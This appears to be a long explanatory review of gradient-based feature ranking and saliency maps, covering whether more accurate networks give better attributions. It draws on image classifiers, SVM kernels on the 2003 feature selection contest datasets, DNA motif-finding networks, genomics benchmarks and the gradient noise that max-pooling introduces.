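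The final classifier was always a WRN-16-4, which if anything should have favoured the WRN's own ranking, so the small network's wins are a little more impressive than they look. The paper calls the WRN the better classifier but doesn't give the small network's test accuracy on all the pixels, so we can't tell how much accuracy someone would have given up by choosing the better ranker.

The small network did much better than the WRN under a different selection method, deep feature selection (DFS). DFS multiplies each input feature by an adjustable weight and trains these weights together with the network, under a penalty that pushes them towards zero. Cancela and colleagues ranked features by the size of their weights, and the small network's ranking was better in 14 of the 16 comparisons, by as much as nine points. This suggests that its advantage isn't specific to gradients. However, the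 inventors of DFS had warned that it works properly only with few layers, so the WRN may have done badly because the method didn't suit it. The WRN's MNIST figures for DFS are also identical to its figures for a combination of SFS and DFS, so one of the two sets may be a copying error.

The study appeared in a journal in 2020, with an abstract that stresses that rankings transfer well between architectures and doesn't mention test accuracy. *E2E-FS* reuses the journal version's image results, which match the 2019 figures. But it lists only one score for each method and feature count, almost always the better of the two rankers' scores, so its readers can't see that the rankers differed.

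### A near-chance classifier with a good ranking

Before the image experiments, Cancela and colleagues had tested whether the ranker and the final classifier need to be the same kind of model. They used support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with a boundary that stays as far as possible from the training examples on either side. The kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are, determines what shapes the boundary can take. They tried four kernels: linear, polynomial, sigmoid and RBF (radial basis function), for which similarity fades with distance. They tested all 16 pairings of ranker kernel and classifier kernel on the five datasets of the 2003 feature selection contest.

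Using the same kernel for ranking and for the final classifier gave the best result in only seven of 20 cases (35%), compared with the 25% expected from picking a kernel at random. Cancela and colleagues concluded that a good ranker matters more than matching the ranker to the final classifier. On Dorothea and Gisette, though, changing the ranker changed the final accuracy by less than one percentage point, so those two datasets provide little evidence for or against this.

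Rankings could also transfer between different kinds of model. On Arcene, an RBF SVM reached 72% with all 10,000 features and 88% with the 19 features that a fully connected neural network ranked highest. With its own ranking, the RBF SVM needed 487 features to reach 88%.

The most striking result is on Madelon, the artificial dataset in which 20 of the 500 features are relevant. The first column of numbers below shows each SVM's own accuracy with all the features. The other columns show the best accuracy an RBF SVM reached using that SVM's ranking, with $\gamma = 0.975$, and how many features it used.

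| Ranker | Ranker's accuracy on all 500 features | Best RBF accuracy with its ranking | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 53.0% | 73.7% | 271 |
| Polynomial | 67.7% | 88.0% | 11 |
| RBF | 68.7% | 89.3% | 12 |
| Sigmoid | 52.3% | 90.8% | 17 |

Madelon has equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so the sigmoid SVM was barely better than chance, but its feature ranking led to the best RBF result in this comparison.

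The sigmoid SVM stayed inaccurate even as repeated removal cleared away the noise features. When a sigmoid SVM used the sigmoid ranking, its best accuracy at any number of features was 52.3%, with all 500. The features that survive each round are exactly the top features in the final ranking, so the ranker's accuracy never exceeded 52.3%.

The sigmoid SVM's narrow lead doesn't show that it is an especially good ranker. The test set has 600 examples, so the difference between 90.8% and 89.3% is only nine examples. With a single pass, the RBF SVM's ranking was the best of the four, at 83.9%. ReliefF, an older method that scores features without training a classifier, reached 91.5% with nine features. Still, the sigmoid SVM's ranking was about as good as those of SVMs with 15 percentage points more accuracy, and far better than that of the linear SVM, which had nearly the same accuracy.

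A badly placed threshold may explain how a classifier with poor test accuracy can still produce a good ranking. Adding a constant to a classifier's score can flip many labels without changing the score's gradient. Something like this probably happened on Dorothea, where the RBF SVM with all the features got 9.7% of test examples right, the same as calling every example positive. A single-pass ranking from that SVM still picked out 138 features with which an RBF SVM reached 95.1%, compared with 90.3% for calling every example negative. An AUROC for each ranker would help to test this explanation, since it doesn't depend on the threshold, but the paper reports only accuracy.

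### Whether max-pooling or overfitting explains the result

Cancela and colleagues had two intuitions about why the small network ranked pixels better on MNIST. The WRN may have overfitted, since it reached a perfect score on the training images, and the small network may have benefited from its max-pooling layers.

The overfitting explanation draws on an experiment with Arcene, which has only 88 training examples for its 10,000 features. An SVM's setting $C$ determines how heavily it penalises errors on the training examples. When $C$ is high, the SVM bends its boundary to fit nearly all the examples. Cancela and colleagues varied $C$ for an RBF ranker while keeping the final classifier fixed. Low values made little difference, but high values made the selected features much worse. The researchers strongly recommended using rankers that resist overfitting.

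This is good evidence that overfitting can spoil a ranking, at least on one small dataset. It is weaker evidence against choosing a ranker by test accuracy, because the paper doesn't report the test accuracy of the overfitted rankers. If it fell along with the quality of their rankings, choosing by test accuracy would have worked.

It's also unclear that the WRN overfit on MNIST. It got 99.69% of the test images right, only 0.31 points below its perfect training score. CIFAR-100 is a much clearer case of overfitting because the gap between training and test accuracy is wide. If overfitting were the main cause, the WRN should have had its worst results there, but CIFAR-100 is the one dataset where its single-pass ranking was better at every feature count.

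A narrower version of the explanation may still hold. SFS computes gradients at the training examples, and if a network has fitted those examples exactly, its gradients there may depend on chance details of training. Cancela, Bolón-Canedo and colleagues argued in an earlier workshop paper, *Uso de técnicas de Saliency para Selección de Características* (2018), that overfitting can make a feature seem relevant only because of the network's random initial weights. If so, averaging over several training runs should help. It brought no substantial improvement in the 2018 experiments, but in the 2019 experiments, on the same five datasets, using more than two runs was significantly better than using one. Computing the gradients on held-out images would be a more direct test.

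Neighbouring pixels tend to carry similar information, and SFS cannot account for this redundancy by itself in a single pass. Cancela and colleagues suggested that max-pooling helps because it lets the network detect these local correlations during training.

If so, the small network's lead should shrink under repeated removal, which also deals with redundancy. The lead did shrink on MNIST at the three smaller feature counts, and on CIFAR-10 it disappeared at the smaller counts. On Fashion-MNIST it grew at one count and shrank at the next two. On CIFAR-100 the small network gained instead, going from 3.7 points behind at 307 features to slightly ahead. So redundancy may explain part of the pattern. Even if it does, these results don't show that max-pooling is the reason the small network handled redundancy better. Whether max-pooling improves gradients in general is a separate question with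 its own evidence.

Both explanations are uncertain because the two networks differ in many ways. The WRN is much deeper, has residual connections and lacks the large fully connected layer. It also trained for 80 passes through the MNIST training images instead of 40. The study didn't isolate the effect of pooling by adding max-pooling layers to the WRN or removing them from the small network, and it didn't isolate the effect of overfitting by stopping the WRN's training early.

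The cap in the gain function may also have contributed to the WRN's worse ranking. SFS reduces the weight of training images that the network gives a probability above 0.999, and a network with a perfect training score probably has many of these. The WRN's ranking could then depend mostly on the minority of images with lower probabilities. Repeating the comparison with a smaller $\epsilon$ would show whether this matters.

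The later work on *E2E-FS* suggests that the accurate network was not the problem by itself. The method gives each feature an adjustable weight between 0 and 1. During training, a growing penalty forces these weights to 0 or 1 until only the desired number of features remains. *E2E-FS* used WRN-16-4 both to choose the features and to classify with them. The table compares the better of its two versions at the smallest feature count with the better of the two SFS rankers at $\gamma = 0.9$.

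| Dataset | Features | Best SFS result | WRN with learned selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 39 | 97.08% | 95.44% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 39 | 82.63% | 86.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 153 | 64.15% | 76.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 153 | 30.74% | 48.65% |

On Fashion-MNIST, where the small network most clearly beat the WRN at ranking pixels, the WRN still found a better set of pixels than either network's gradients did. The WRN could evidently find good features on three of the four datasets, but its input gradients were a poor way to identify them.

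*E2E-FS* also tested a small fully connected network, chosen because it clearly overfits. The method still beat the alternatives it was compared with, including on Madelon. This is compatible with the Arcene result, since a ranking by gradients may be more sensitive to overfitting than a selection learned during training. But the follow-up did not compare rankers of different accuracy or test max-pooling.

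*Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (2025) studies selecting features by their average input gradients. It proves that, under certain assumptions and with enough data, a selection procedure can limit the expected share of irrelevant features among those it picks. The proof doesn't require training to have reached a minimum of the loss, so the guarantee doesn't depend on having the best-fitting network. It does require a fully connected first layer, which neither of the image networks has. The paper leaves open which architectures find the most relevant features, and lists depth, width and residual connections among the properties that might matter.

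### A less accurate network that was harder to fool

Cancela and colleagues ended with a different test of whether a classifier can be trusted. They took an image of a handwritten digit and used the gradients to change its pixels until the WRN gave a chosen wrong label a probability above 95%. They repeated this for every label. The altered images all still looked like the original with some random noise added.

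They then retrained the WRN with random noise added to its training images. Test accuracy fell from 99.69% to 99.37%, or from 31 to 63 errors on MNIST's 10,000 test images. But they had to change an image much more to make this network mislabel it, and a person could often see the new digit in the result. They called the retrained network the more reliable model despite its lower accuracy.

The comparison relies on one starting image and a visual judgement, and the paper leaves a numerical measure of robustness to future work. It also concerns how the output responds to changes in the pixels, which is closely related to ranking them but not the same. Cancela and colleagues didn't rank pixels with the noise-trained network, so they couldn't say whether it would have selected a better set despite its lower accuracy.

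## DNA classifiers with similar accuracy and different explanations

Cancela and colleagues couldn't tell whether max-pooling helped their small network, because their two image networks differed in many other ways. Researchers who train networks on DNA have come closer to an answer by varying the size of the pooling windows while holding almost everything else fixed, and by comparing hundreds of networks with nearly the same AUROC. They also know which features matter, because they generate the sequences themselves.

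### Planted motifs as ground truth

DNA is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors bind to short patterns in it, known as motifs, and help switch nearby genes on or off. One factor, MAX, binds to CACGTG. Most motifs allow some variation, so biologists describe them by how often each letter occurs at each position.

To build a test, an experimenter generates random DNA, inserts known motifs at random positions and labels each sequence by the motifs it contains. A good saliency map should highlight the inserted letters and little else. The method is still in use, and software such as *inMOTIFin* (2025) inserts the motifs automatically.

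This ground truth is slightly flawed because random DNA sometimes contains a motif by chance. A given six-letter string turns up in about 5% of random 200-letter sequences. A network that highlights one of these chance copies has detected the right pattern, but the experimenter will count the highlight as an error.

### How pool size changes what the filters learn

In *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, Koo and Eddy (2019) trained networks to identify which of 12 motifs each DNA sequence contained. The data were 25,000 sequences of 200 letters, each with one to five planted motifs. All the main networks had two convolutional layers, each followed by max-pooling. The first layer had 30 filters (grids of weights), each covering 19 letters.

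Koo and Eddy varied the first pool size from 1 (no pooling) to 100 and set the second so that their product was always 100, which kept the input to the next layer the same size. For each first-layer filter, they collected the stretches of DNA that activated it most strongly, combined them into a pattern and checked whether it matched a planted motif. They repeated the experiment on real DNA sequences that at least one of the 12 transcription factors binds in laboratory tests. For the real sequences, a "relevant" motif is the known motif of one of the 12 factors.

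| First pool size | AUROC, planted motifs | Filters matching a planted motif | AUROC, real DNA | Filters matching a relevant motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.972 | 0.7% | 0.918 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.966 | 0.7% | 0.911 | 10.7% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 12.7% | 0.907 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 97.3% | 0.903 | 75.3% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 98.0% | 0.903 | 74.7% |
| 50 | 0.961 | 92.0% | 0.903 | 73.3% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 88.0% | 0.889 | 74.0% |

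The figures are averages over five training runs, so 0.7% means that one filter out of 150 matched a planted motif. With a pool size of 25, 147 of the 150 filters matched one, but the AUROC was only 0.001 higher than with no pooling.

On real DNA, the network with the highest AUROC had the fewest matching filters. Koo and Eddy attribute this to the richer set of patterns in real DNA, which leaves a network that stores one whole motif per filter with too few filters. When they increased the number of filters from 30 to 120 in the network with pool size 25, its AUROC on real DNA rose from 0.903 to 0.920, slightly above the 0.918 of the original network without pooling. The network with readable filters had therefore scored lower mostly because it had too few of them.

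### Why large pools lead to whole motifs

Koo and Eddy explain the effect with a toy example. Suppose one first-layer filter has learned CAC and another GTG. The network must distinguish three patterns: CACGTG, GTGCAC and CACNNNGTG, where N can be any letter. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each window but discards its position. The table shows a simplified version in which the windows line up with the patterns and a filter outputs 1 where its letters occur.

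| Pattern | CAC filter, pool size 3 | GTG filter, pool size 3 | CAC filter, pool size 20 | GTG filter, pool size 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACGTG | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GTGCAC | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CACNNNGTG | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a pool size of 3, the second layer still receives information about the order and spacing of the parts, so it can assemble whole motifs. The training error therefore falls even when the first-layer filters learn only fragments. With a pool size of 20, the second layer cannot distinguish the three patterns, so the error stays high until the first layer learns whole motifs.

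Further experiments support this account. Koo and Eddy shortened the first-layer filters to three letters, too few for a whole motif. With a pool size of 2, the AUROC was still 0.968, because later layers could combine the fragments. With a pool size of 50, it dropped to 0.648.

They also obtained whole motifs without large pools. In a network with a pool size of 2, they narrowed the second-layer filters to a single position, so that layer could no longer combine neighbouring fragments. The share of first-layer filters matching a planted motif rose from 0.7% to 74.7%, while the AUROC barely changed (0.969). Whether first-layer filters learn whole motifs apparently depends on whether later layers can assemble the parts, and pool size is one thing that affects this.

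The networks with small pools also learned the motifs, but in deeper layers. In the network with no pooling after its first layer, 84.7% of the second-layer filters matched a planted motif.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about feature rankings, because Koo and Eddy compared filters, not input gradients. A gradient passes through every layer, so a network that assembles motifs in its second layer could in principle have an excellent saliency map even if its first-layer filters are unreadable.

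The study also shows that judging a network by whether its filters resemble known motifs can be misleading. With a pool size of 4, 45.3% of filters matched some motif in JASPAR, a database of known motifs, but only 12.7% matched one of the 12 that Koo and Eddy had planted. Most of those matches would have looked like discoveries to someone who didn't know which motifs had been planted.

### From filters to saliency maps

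In *Designing Interpretable Convolution-Based Hybrid Networks for Genomics*, Ghotra, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks with readable filters also have better gradients. They trained networks to recognise sequences containing at least three motifs from a set of five. Some networks had one convolutional layer and a pool size of 24, and others had smaller pools and more layers. For each sequence labelled positive, they multiplied the gradient by the input and compared the scores at positions where motifs had been planted with those elsewhere.

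They also varied the activation function, the non-linear step after the first layer, which is usually ReLU. *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs in convolutional networks with exponential activations* (Koo and Ploenzke, 2021) had proposed using an exponential there instead. If a filter's raw response is 1 for a weak match and 5 for a strong one, ReLU passes on 1 and 5, while the exponential passes on about 2.7 and 148. A strong match then counts about 55 times as much as a weak one instead of five times. This makes it easier for the network to pick out a motif from the background, but only if the filter responds to the motif and little else.

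Ghotra and colleagues found that the exponential activation improved the saliency maps a great deal in the networks with small pools, but only slightly with the large pool, where ReLU filters already learned whole motifs. They concluded that networks with whole motifs in the first layer have more reliable saliency maps. They suggested that a network built from fragments computes a noisier function, which can still give the right labels but has noisy gradients. They didn't test this directly, and their networks with small pools were also deeper, so pooling and depth changed together.

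Ghotra and colleagues stacked up to four transformer layers, which combine information from distant positions, on top of the convolutional layers. The quality of the saliency maps still depended mainly on the choice of early layers.

This study is not an example of accuracy and explanation quality coming apart. With small pools, the exponential raised both.

### Hundreds of accurate networks compared

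Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues (2022) made the largest direct comparison in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*. They used a similar task, in which positive sequences contain at least three motifs from a set of five and negative sequences draw on a larger pool that includes 50 others. They trained 390 networks and kept the 327 with an AUROC above 0.97.

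All the networks had four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They differed in the first activation (ReLU or exponential), the training method, and whether they used batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network during training. The training methods were standard training and six variations, such as adding noise to the inputs or training on blends of two sequences. The networks covered 26 combinations, most of those possible.

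To score a network's saliency maps, Majdandzic and colleagues computed a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{mean score at planted motif positions}}{\text{mean of the ten highest scores at other positions}}$$

If motif positions average 0.6 and the ten worst false alarms average 0.3, the ratio is 2. The measure is demanding because it compares typical motif positions with the most misleading background positions. Majdandzic and colleagues chose it because a biologist looking for motifs starts with the highest scores and would be misled by false alarms among them. Accidental copies of a motif would also count as false alarms, which could lower even an excellent network's ratio.

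They found no correlation between test performance and the ratio. The networks with standard training give a sense of the spread:

| First activation | Batch normalisation | Mean AUROC | Mean signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | No | 0.974 | 0.78 |
| ReLU | Yes | 0.981 | 1.48 |
| Exponential | No | 0.976 | 1.72 |
| Exponential | Yes | 0.974 | 2.45 |

The first and last rows have the same AUROC, but the ratio in the last is three times as high. Someone who picked the classifier with the highest AUROC would have gotten the second-worst saliency maps of the four.

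The activation function accounts for much of this difference. The study includes 13 pairs of combinations that differ only in whether they use an exponential or a ReLU activation. In every pair, the exponential version had the higher ratio, which indicates better saliency maps. The ratio averaged 2.10 with the exponential and 0.99 with ReLU, while the AUROC averaged 0.978 with both.

The correlation between each combination's average AUROC and its average ratio is 0.24 over all 26 combinations, but it is 0.71 among the 13 ReLU combinations and 0.06 among the 13 exponential ones. So AUROC may have been a fairly good guide among ReLU networks, and the overall correlation is low partly because the choice of activation outweighs the other differences between combinations.

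These correlations are between a small number of group averages, some of which come from very few networks (only three for one ReLU combination). Still, they suggest that "no correlation" is too strong a summary for networks of a similar design.

The AUROC cutoff is another reason for caution, because selecting only networks above a high threshold can hide a correlation that exists over a wider range. The average AUROCs run only from 0.973 to 0.983, so the result applies to a choice between networks that are all very accurate. A network with an AUROC of 0.65 would probably not have equally good maps.

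Researchers often have to choose between models with similar accuracy. In their review *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) note that broad searches over architectures and training settings routinely produce several such models.

Labelson, Tripathy and Koo (2021), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods*, had reached a compatible conclusion from a study of regularisation, which covers techniques that discourage overfitting. They found that better test performance did not imply better saliency maps. But they saw no clear trade-off between the two, and well-tuned conventional techniques could do well on both. Some networks are therefore accurate and have good gradients, but they are difficult to recognise.

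### A source of noise that test data cannot reveal

One reason for the mismatch is how DNA is encoded for networks. The usual format, one-hot encoding, represents each position by four numbers, one per letter. An A is 1, 0, 0, 0 and a C is 0, 1, 0, 0. The four numbers always add up to 1.

Suppose we take a trained network with output $f(x)$ and change it to

$$f(x) + c\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$$

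where $x_A$ to $x_T$ are the four numbers at some position and $c$ is any constant. The expression in brackets is zero for every real DNA sequence, so every prediction stays the same. But all four gradients at that position go up by $c$. This is much like adding the same function to every logit, which changes the gradients without affecting the probabilities. Test sequences can't reveal the change because they are one-hot encoded as well.

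In *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) showed that ordinary training leaves a good deal of this meaningless component in the gradient. They measured the angle between the gradient at each position and the plane on which real DNA lies. In a typical saliency map, the angle exceeded 45 degrees at about 10–20% of positions, where the meaningless component was therefore larger than the meaningful one.

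The correction subtracts the average of the four gradients at each position from each of them. If the gradients for A, C, G and T are 5.2, 4.8, 5.0 and 5.0, the average is 5 and the corrected values are 0.2, −0.2, 0 and 0, so a position that looked very important turns out to matter little. On synthetic sequences, the correction consistently improved saliency maps and the maps from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

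The correction is one line of code that subtracts an average, so it can't smooth a network's jagged response to real changes of letter. The 2022 study points to "benign overfitting" as a likely cause of this jaggedness. In benign overfitting, a network fits chance details of its training examples without losing accuracy on new ones, but its gradients get worse. Nagai and colleagues give much the same explanation, noting that training rewards accurate predictions and not smoothness. Neither paper tests how much of the noise comes from such overfitting.

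### Two measures of consistency

A biologist with real data can't compute the signal-to-noise ratio, because it requires knowing where the motifs are. Majdandzic and colleagues therefore looked for a substitute that requires only the saliency maps. They reasoned that a real motif should recur across many sequences, whereas noise should fall on different letters in each one.

Their simpler measure counts short strings of letters, called k-mers. They used strings of six, of which there are 4,096. For each test sequence:

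1. Mark the positions with the top 10% of attribution scores.
2. Extend each marked stretch by two letters at one end, since scores within a motif are often uneven.
3. Count the six-letter strings inside the marked stretches.

They add up these counts over all test sequences and convert them to frequencies $p(w)$ for each string $w$. They do the same for the complete sequences, which gives baseline frequencies $q(w)$. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

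$$D = \sum_w p(w)\,\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

If the marked stretches are no different from the rest of the DNA, the score is 0. Suppose all strings are equally common in the sequences, but only a quarter of them appear in the marked stretches, again in equal shares. Then $p(w)$ is four times $q(w)$ for each string that appears there, and the score is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. The averages for the 26 combinations ran from 0.10 to 1.34.

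The other measure, k-attr-mean, uses the attribution scores themselves. It corrects the gradients as described above, then averages the four values at each position with those of its two neighbours. Since the corrected values add up to zero, three numbers can describe them, so each position becomes a point in three-dimensional space. The measure keeps the positions with the top 10% of scores in each sequence and records the direction of each point from the origin.

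These directions form tight clusters if a network responds to the same motifs repeatedly, and spread out if its maps are mostly noise. To quantify the clustering, Majdandzic and colleagues divide the directions into a fine grid, measure how much weight falls in each cell, and compute the divergence from a blurred copy of the grid. Blurring changes tight clusters a lot but barely changes an even spread, so a larger divergence means tighter clusters.

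The paper reports that both measures follow the general trend of the signal-to-noise ratio, and that k-attr-mean is more sensitive. The averages for the 26 combinations suggest that its greater sensitivity depends on the type of network. The table gives each measure's correlation with the ratio, calculated from those averages.

| Measure | All 26 combinations | 13 with ReLU | 13 with exponential |
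|---|---|---|---|
| k-mer | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| k-attr-mean | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.64 |

Most of k-attr-mean's success comes from separating exponential networks from ReLU ones. Among ReLU networks, it is almost no help in identifying which has the better maps. The simpler k-mer score works well there, and even AUROC works better than k-attr-mean.

### The test on chromatin models

Majdandzic and colleagues then applied both measures to 26 existing networks trained on real data. These networks predict chromatin accessibility, meaning how open a stretch of DNA is to proteins, in 15 human cell lines from sequences of 2,048 letters. Some classify stretches as open or closed, and others predict the amount of signal. The researchers compared the networks using 3,968 saliency maps for one cell line and scored performance by the correlation between predicted and measured accessibility.

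The best predictors did not have the most consistent saliency maps. In one group of eight networks that predict the amount of signal and use exponential activations, four are ordinary convolutional networks and four have residual connections. The residual networks predicted better, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.69 against about 0.60 for the ordinary ones. But their k-attr-mean scores were 0.25 to 0.30, compared with 0.49 to 0.53 for the ordinary networks. Their saliency maps were also less consistent by the k-mer scores.

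The consistency scores can't show that the more accurate networks have worse explanations. A network that learns a few motifs well will score higher than one that learns many, as Majdandzic and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each motif accounts for ten six-letter strings, all equally common. A network whose maps highlight one motif would have a k-mer score of $\log(4096/10)$, or 6.0, while a more accurate network whose maps highlight five would score $\log(4096/50)$, or 4.4. The residual networks may have predicted better because they use more patterns.

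The two measures can also give conflicting results. One network, a version of the Basset architecture, has the lowest k-mer score of all 26 and the second-highest k-attr-mean score. Majdandzic and colleagues compared maps from three similarly accurate models by eye and found that those with higher scores showed known motifs more clearly. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison covers few models and relies on motifs biologists already know.

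Measuring consistency can also miss errors other than noise. If a network relies on a misleading pattern that appears in every sequence, its maps will be very consistent. Majdandzic and colleagues suggest using consistency as a second criterion alongside test performance, not as a replacement for it.

### Real binding sites and human genomes

Consistent errors of this kind seem to be common in real DNA. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested five attribution methods on three large pretrained DNA models. After training on data for five transcription factors, all three models predicted binding reasonably well. For each sequence, Zhou and colleagues measured how much of the stretch with the highest total attribution overlapped the known binding site.

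On one of the models, every method gave a median overlap above 50% for CTCF, a factor with a long and distinctive motif, but close to zero for SP1 and TBP. SP1 binds in regions rich in G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the explanations reflect this background composition instead of the motif.

The maps could still describe the model correctly. If the model recognises SP1 regions by their high share of G and C, a faithful map shouldn't single out the binding site. Masking the top-ranked letters for SP1 and TBP barely changed the predictions until most of the sequence was masked, as we would expect if the evidence were spread over the whole sequence. Such a model is accurate, and its maps may be faithful, but it is a poor tool for finding where SP1 binds. Zhou and colleagues did not compare models by accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether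 a more accurate one would have done better.

Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, trained networks to predict height from more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. This is a regression task, but it poses the same attribution problem as classification. They added 400 artificial variants to the real data as known features, each weakly related to height through an additive, dominant, or recessive effect or an interaction with another variant.

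The top 1% of variants, ranked by average absolute gradient, contained all 100 additive variants and 99 of the 100 dominant ones, but only 15 of the recessive ones and 20 of those that act in pairs. An overall score for the ranking would not show that it found nearly all the simple effects but missed most of the complicated ones.

In a separate test, Reynolds and Pan trained ten networks that differed only in their random initial weights and the order of the training data. For the median variant, the standard deviation of the importance score across the ten networks was 38% of the mean with plain gradients and about 45% with integrated gradients. Plain gradients also scored best on a combined measure of recall, precision and stability.

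They did not report whether the more accurate of the ten networks produced better rankings. Someone could test this with their setup by planting the artificial variants in the data for all ten networks and comparing each network's accuracy with the number of variants it recovered.

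## Max-pooling and noise in the gradients of image classifiers

Koo and Eddy's DNA networks learned cleaner filters with large max-pooling windows, and Cancela and colleagues suspected that max-pooling helped their small network rank pixels. In research on photographs, however, max-pooling seems to add fine-grained noise to the input gradient in both trained and untrained networks. Held-out accuracy measures what a network has learned, so it is unlikely to reveal noise that is present before training.

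### How a gradient passes back through pooling

To compute an input gradient, a program starts at the output and works back towards the image one layer at a time. When it reaches a pooling layer, it has one gradient for each window and has to divide it among the values in that window. For example, a 2 × 2 window might hold 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and receive a gradient of 1 from the layer above.

Max-pooling outputs the first value, 0.9. Slightly changing any of the other three values doesn't change the output, so the first value receives the whole gradient and the others receive 0. Average-pooling outputs 0.625, and each value receives a quarter of the gradient.

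Now let the second value rise from 0.8 to 0.91:

| Value | Max-pooling, before | Max-pooling, after | Average-pooling, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8, then 0.91 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

A small change to an image can move the whole gradient of a max-pooling operation to another position, even if it raises the output by only 0.01, which would barely affect the prediction. Two nearly identical images can therefore have bright pixels in different places on their saliency maps.

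Max-pooling's gradient is correct for tiny changes but a poor guide to larger ones. If the first value in the original window dropped from 0.9 to zero, the output would fall by only 0.1, because 0.8 would become the largest value. Extrapolating from the gradient gives a fall of 0.9. Neighbouring positions in a photograph often hold similar values, and when they do, which one receives the gradient is close to arbitrary.

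Strided convolutions leave their own pattern in the gradients. The stride is how far the grid of weights moves at each step, so a convolution with stride 2 skips every other position and halves the width and height of its output. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) applies a 2 × 2 grid with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 to a 16 × 16 image at stride 2. Each pixel is multiplied by exactly one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed output is the grid repeated across the image, with a −1 in one corner of every 2 × 2 block. At stride 1, every pixel away from the edge would be multiplied by each of the four weights once and have the same gradient, 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.

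Larger grids have a similar problem. With a 3 × 3 grid and stride 2, some pixels are multiplied by one weight, some by two and others by four. This pattern depends only on a pixel's position, so it stays in the same place in every image, whereas the pattern from max-pooling changes from image to image because it depends on which values are largest.

### Measuring the noise layer by layer

In *Saliency Strikes Back* (2024), Muzellec, Fel and colleagues asked why gradient-based attribution methods tend to score lower on faithfulness than slower, gradient-free methods like RISE. They suspected that gradients contain too much fine detail.

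Muzellec and colleagues measured the detail in the maps with the Fourier transform, which describes a map as a sum of waves, with low frequencies making up broad patches and high frequencies making up differences between neighbouring pixels. They computed the strength of each frequency, averaged it over 1,000 images and all directions, and fitted a straight line to the result. Smooth maps produce a steep downward slope, while a slope near zero indicates a lot of fine texture.

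On a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, the gradient-based maps had more high-frequency power than maps from RISE and similar methods, with Grad-CAM in between. Part of this gap arises because RISE implicitly smooths its maps, as Møller and colleagues point out, and Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse grid.

Muzellec and colleagues then traced the gradient back through the ResNet50 from the output to the image. The gradient's high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling layer between blocks and stayed roughly level within each block. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar pattern, so the jumps come from the architecture, not from training. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, the convolutions gradually reduced the high-frequency content within each block, but the next max-pooling layer increased it again.

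Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling made the gradients much smoother in both ResNet50 and VGG16. The ResNet50 experiment doesn't isolate the effect of max-pooling, because Muzellec and colleagues replaced the strided convolutions at the same time. The VGG16 result is stronger evidence, since that network shrinks its feature maps only by pooling. In VGG16, the average-pooling layers left less high-frequency power in the gradient than the convolutions did.

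Skipping positions during max-pooling also contributes to the noise. In VGG16, the gradient contained less high-frequency noise when the pooling windows moved one position at a time, so that they overlapped, than when they moved with a stride of 2. Raising the stride from 2 to 4 made little further difference.

Muzellec and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the networks after switching to average-pooling, and they report neither accuracy nor faithfulness for the altered networks. Without retraining, later layers that had learned from maxima would receive averages instead, such as 0.625 rather than 0.9 in the window above. The experiment is good evidence that the type of pooling affects the texture of the gradient, but it leaves open whether a network with average-pooling would give better explanations and how much accuracy it would lose.

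A smoother gradient is only an improvement if the fine detail was uninformative. To test this, Muzellec and colleagues used the gradient to predict how the output changes when the image changes slightly:

$$f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \varepsilon \cdot \nabla f(x)$$

The prediction error stayed close to that of the full gradient as more and more high frequencies were removed from $\nabla f(x)$, even when only the lowest frequencies were left. It was still well below the error from a gradient of all zeros, a shuffled gradient or random noise.

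That result depends on which changes $\varepsilon$ one tries. If every pixel gets slightly brighter, the high frequencies of the gradient cancel out, so removing them makes no difference. The high frequencies matter when neighbouring pixels change in different directions.

### Filtering the gradient

Muzellec and colleagues also propose a fix, FORGrad, that doesn't change the classifier. It takes the Fourier transform of the gradient, removes every frequency above a cut-off and transforms the result back. The attribution method then uses the filtered gradient in place of the original.

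The best cut-off varied, so they chose one for each combination of network and attribution method. They tried values from 224, which leaves the gradient unchanged, down to values that leave only broad blobs, and kept the one with the highest average faithfulness on 1,280 ImageNet images. They then measured faithfulness on a different 1,280 images.

The table shows faithfulness before and after filtering. VarGrad is similar to SmoothGrad but uses the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of an image instead of their mean. ConvNeXt is a more recent convolutional network, and ViT is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. The table includes RISE for comparison.

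| Attribution method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
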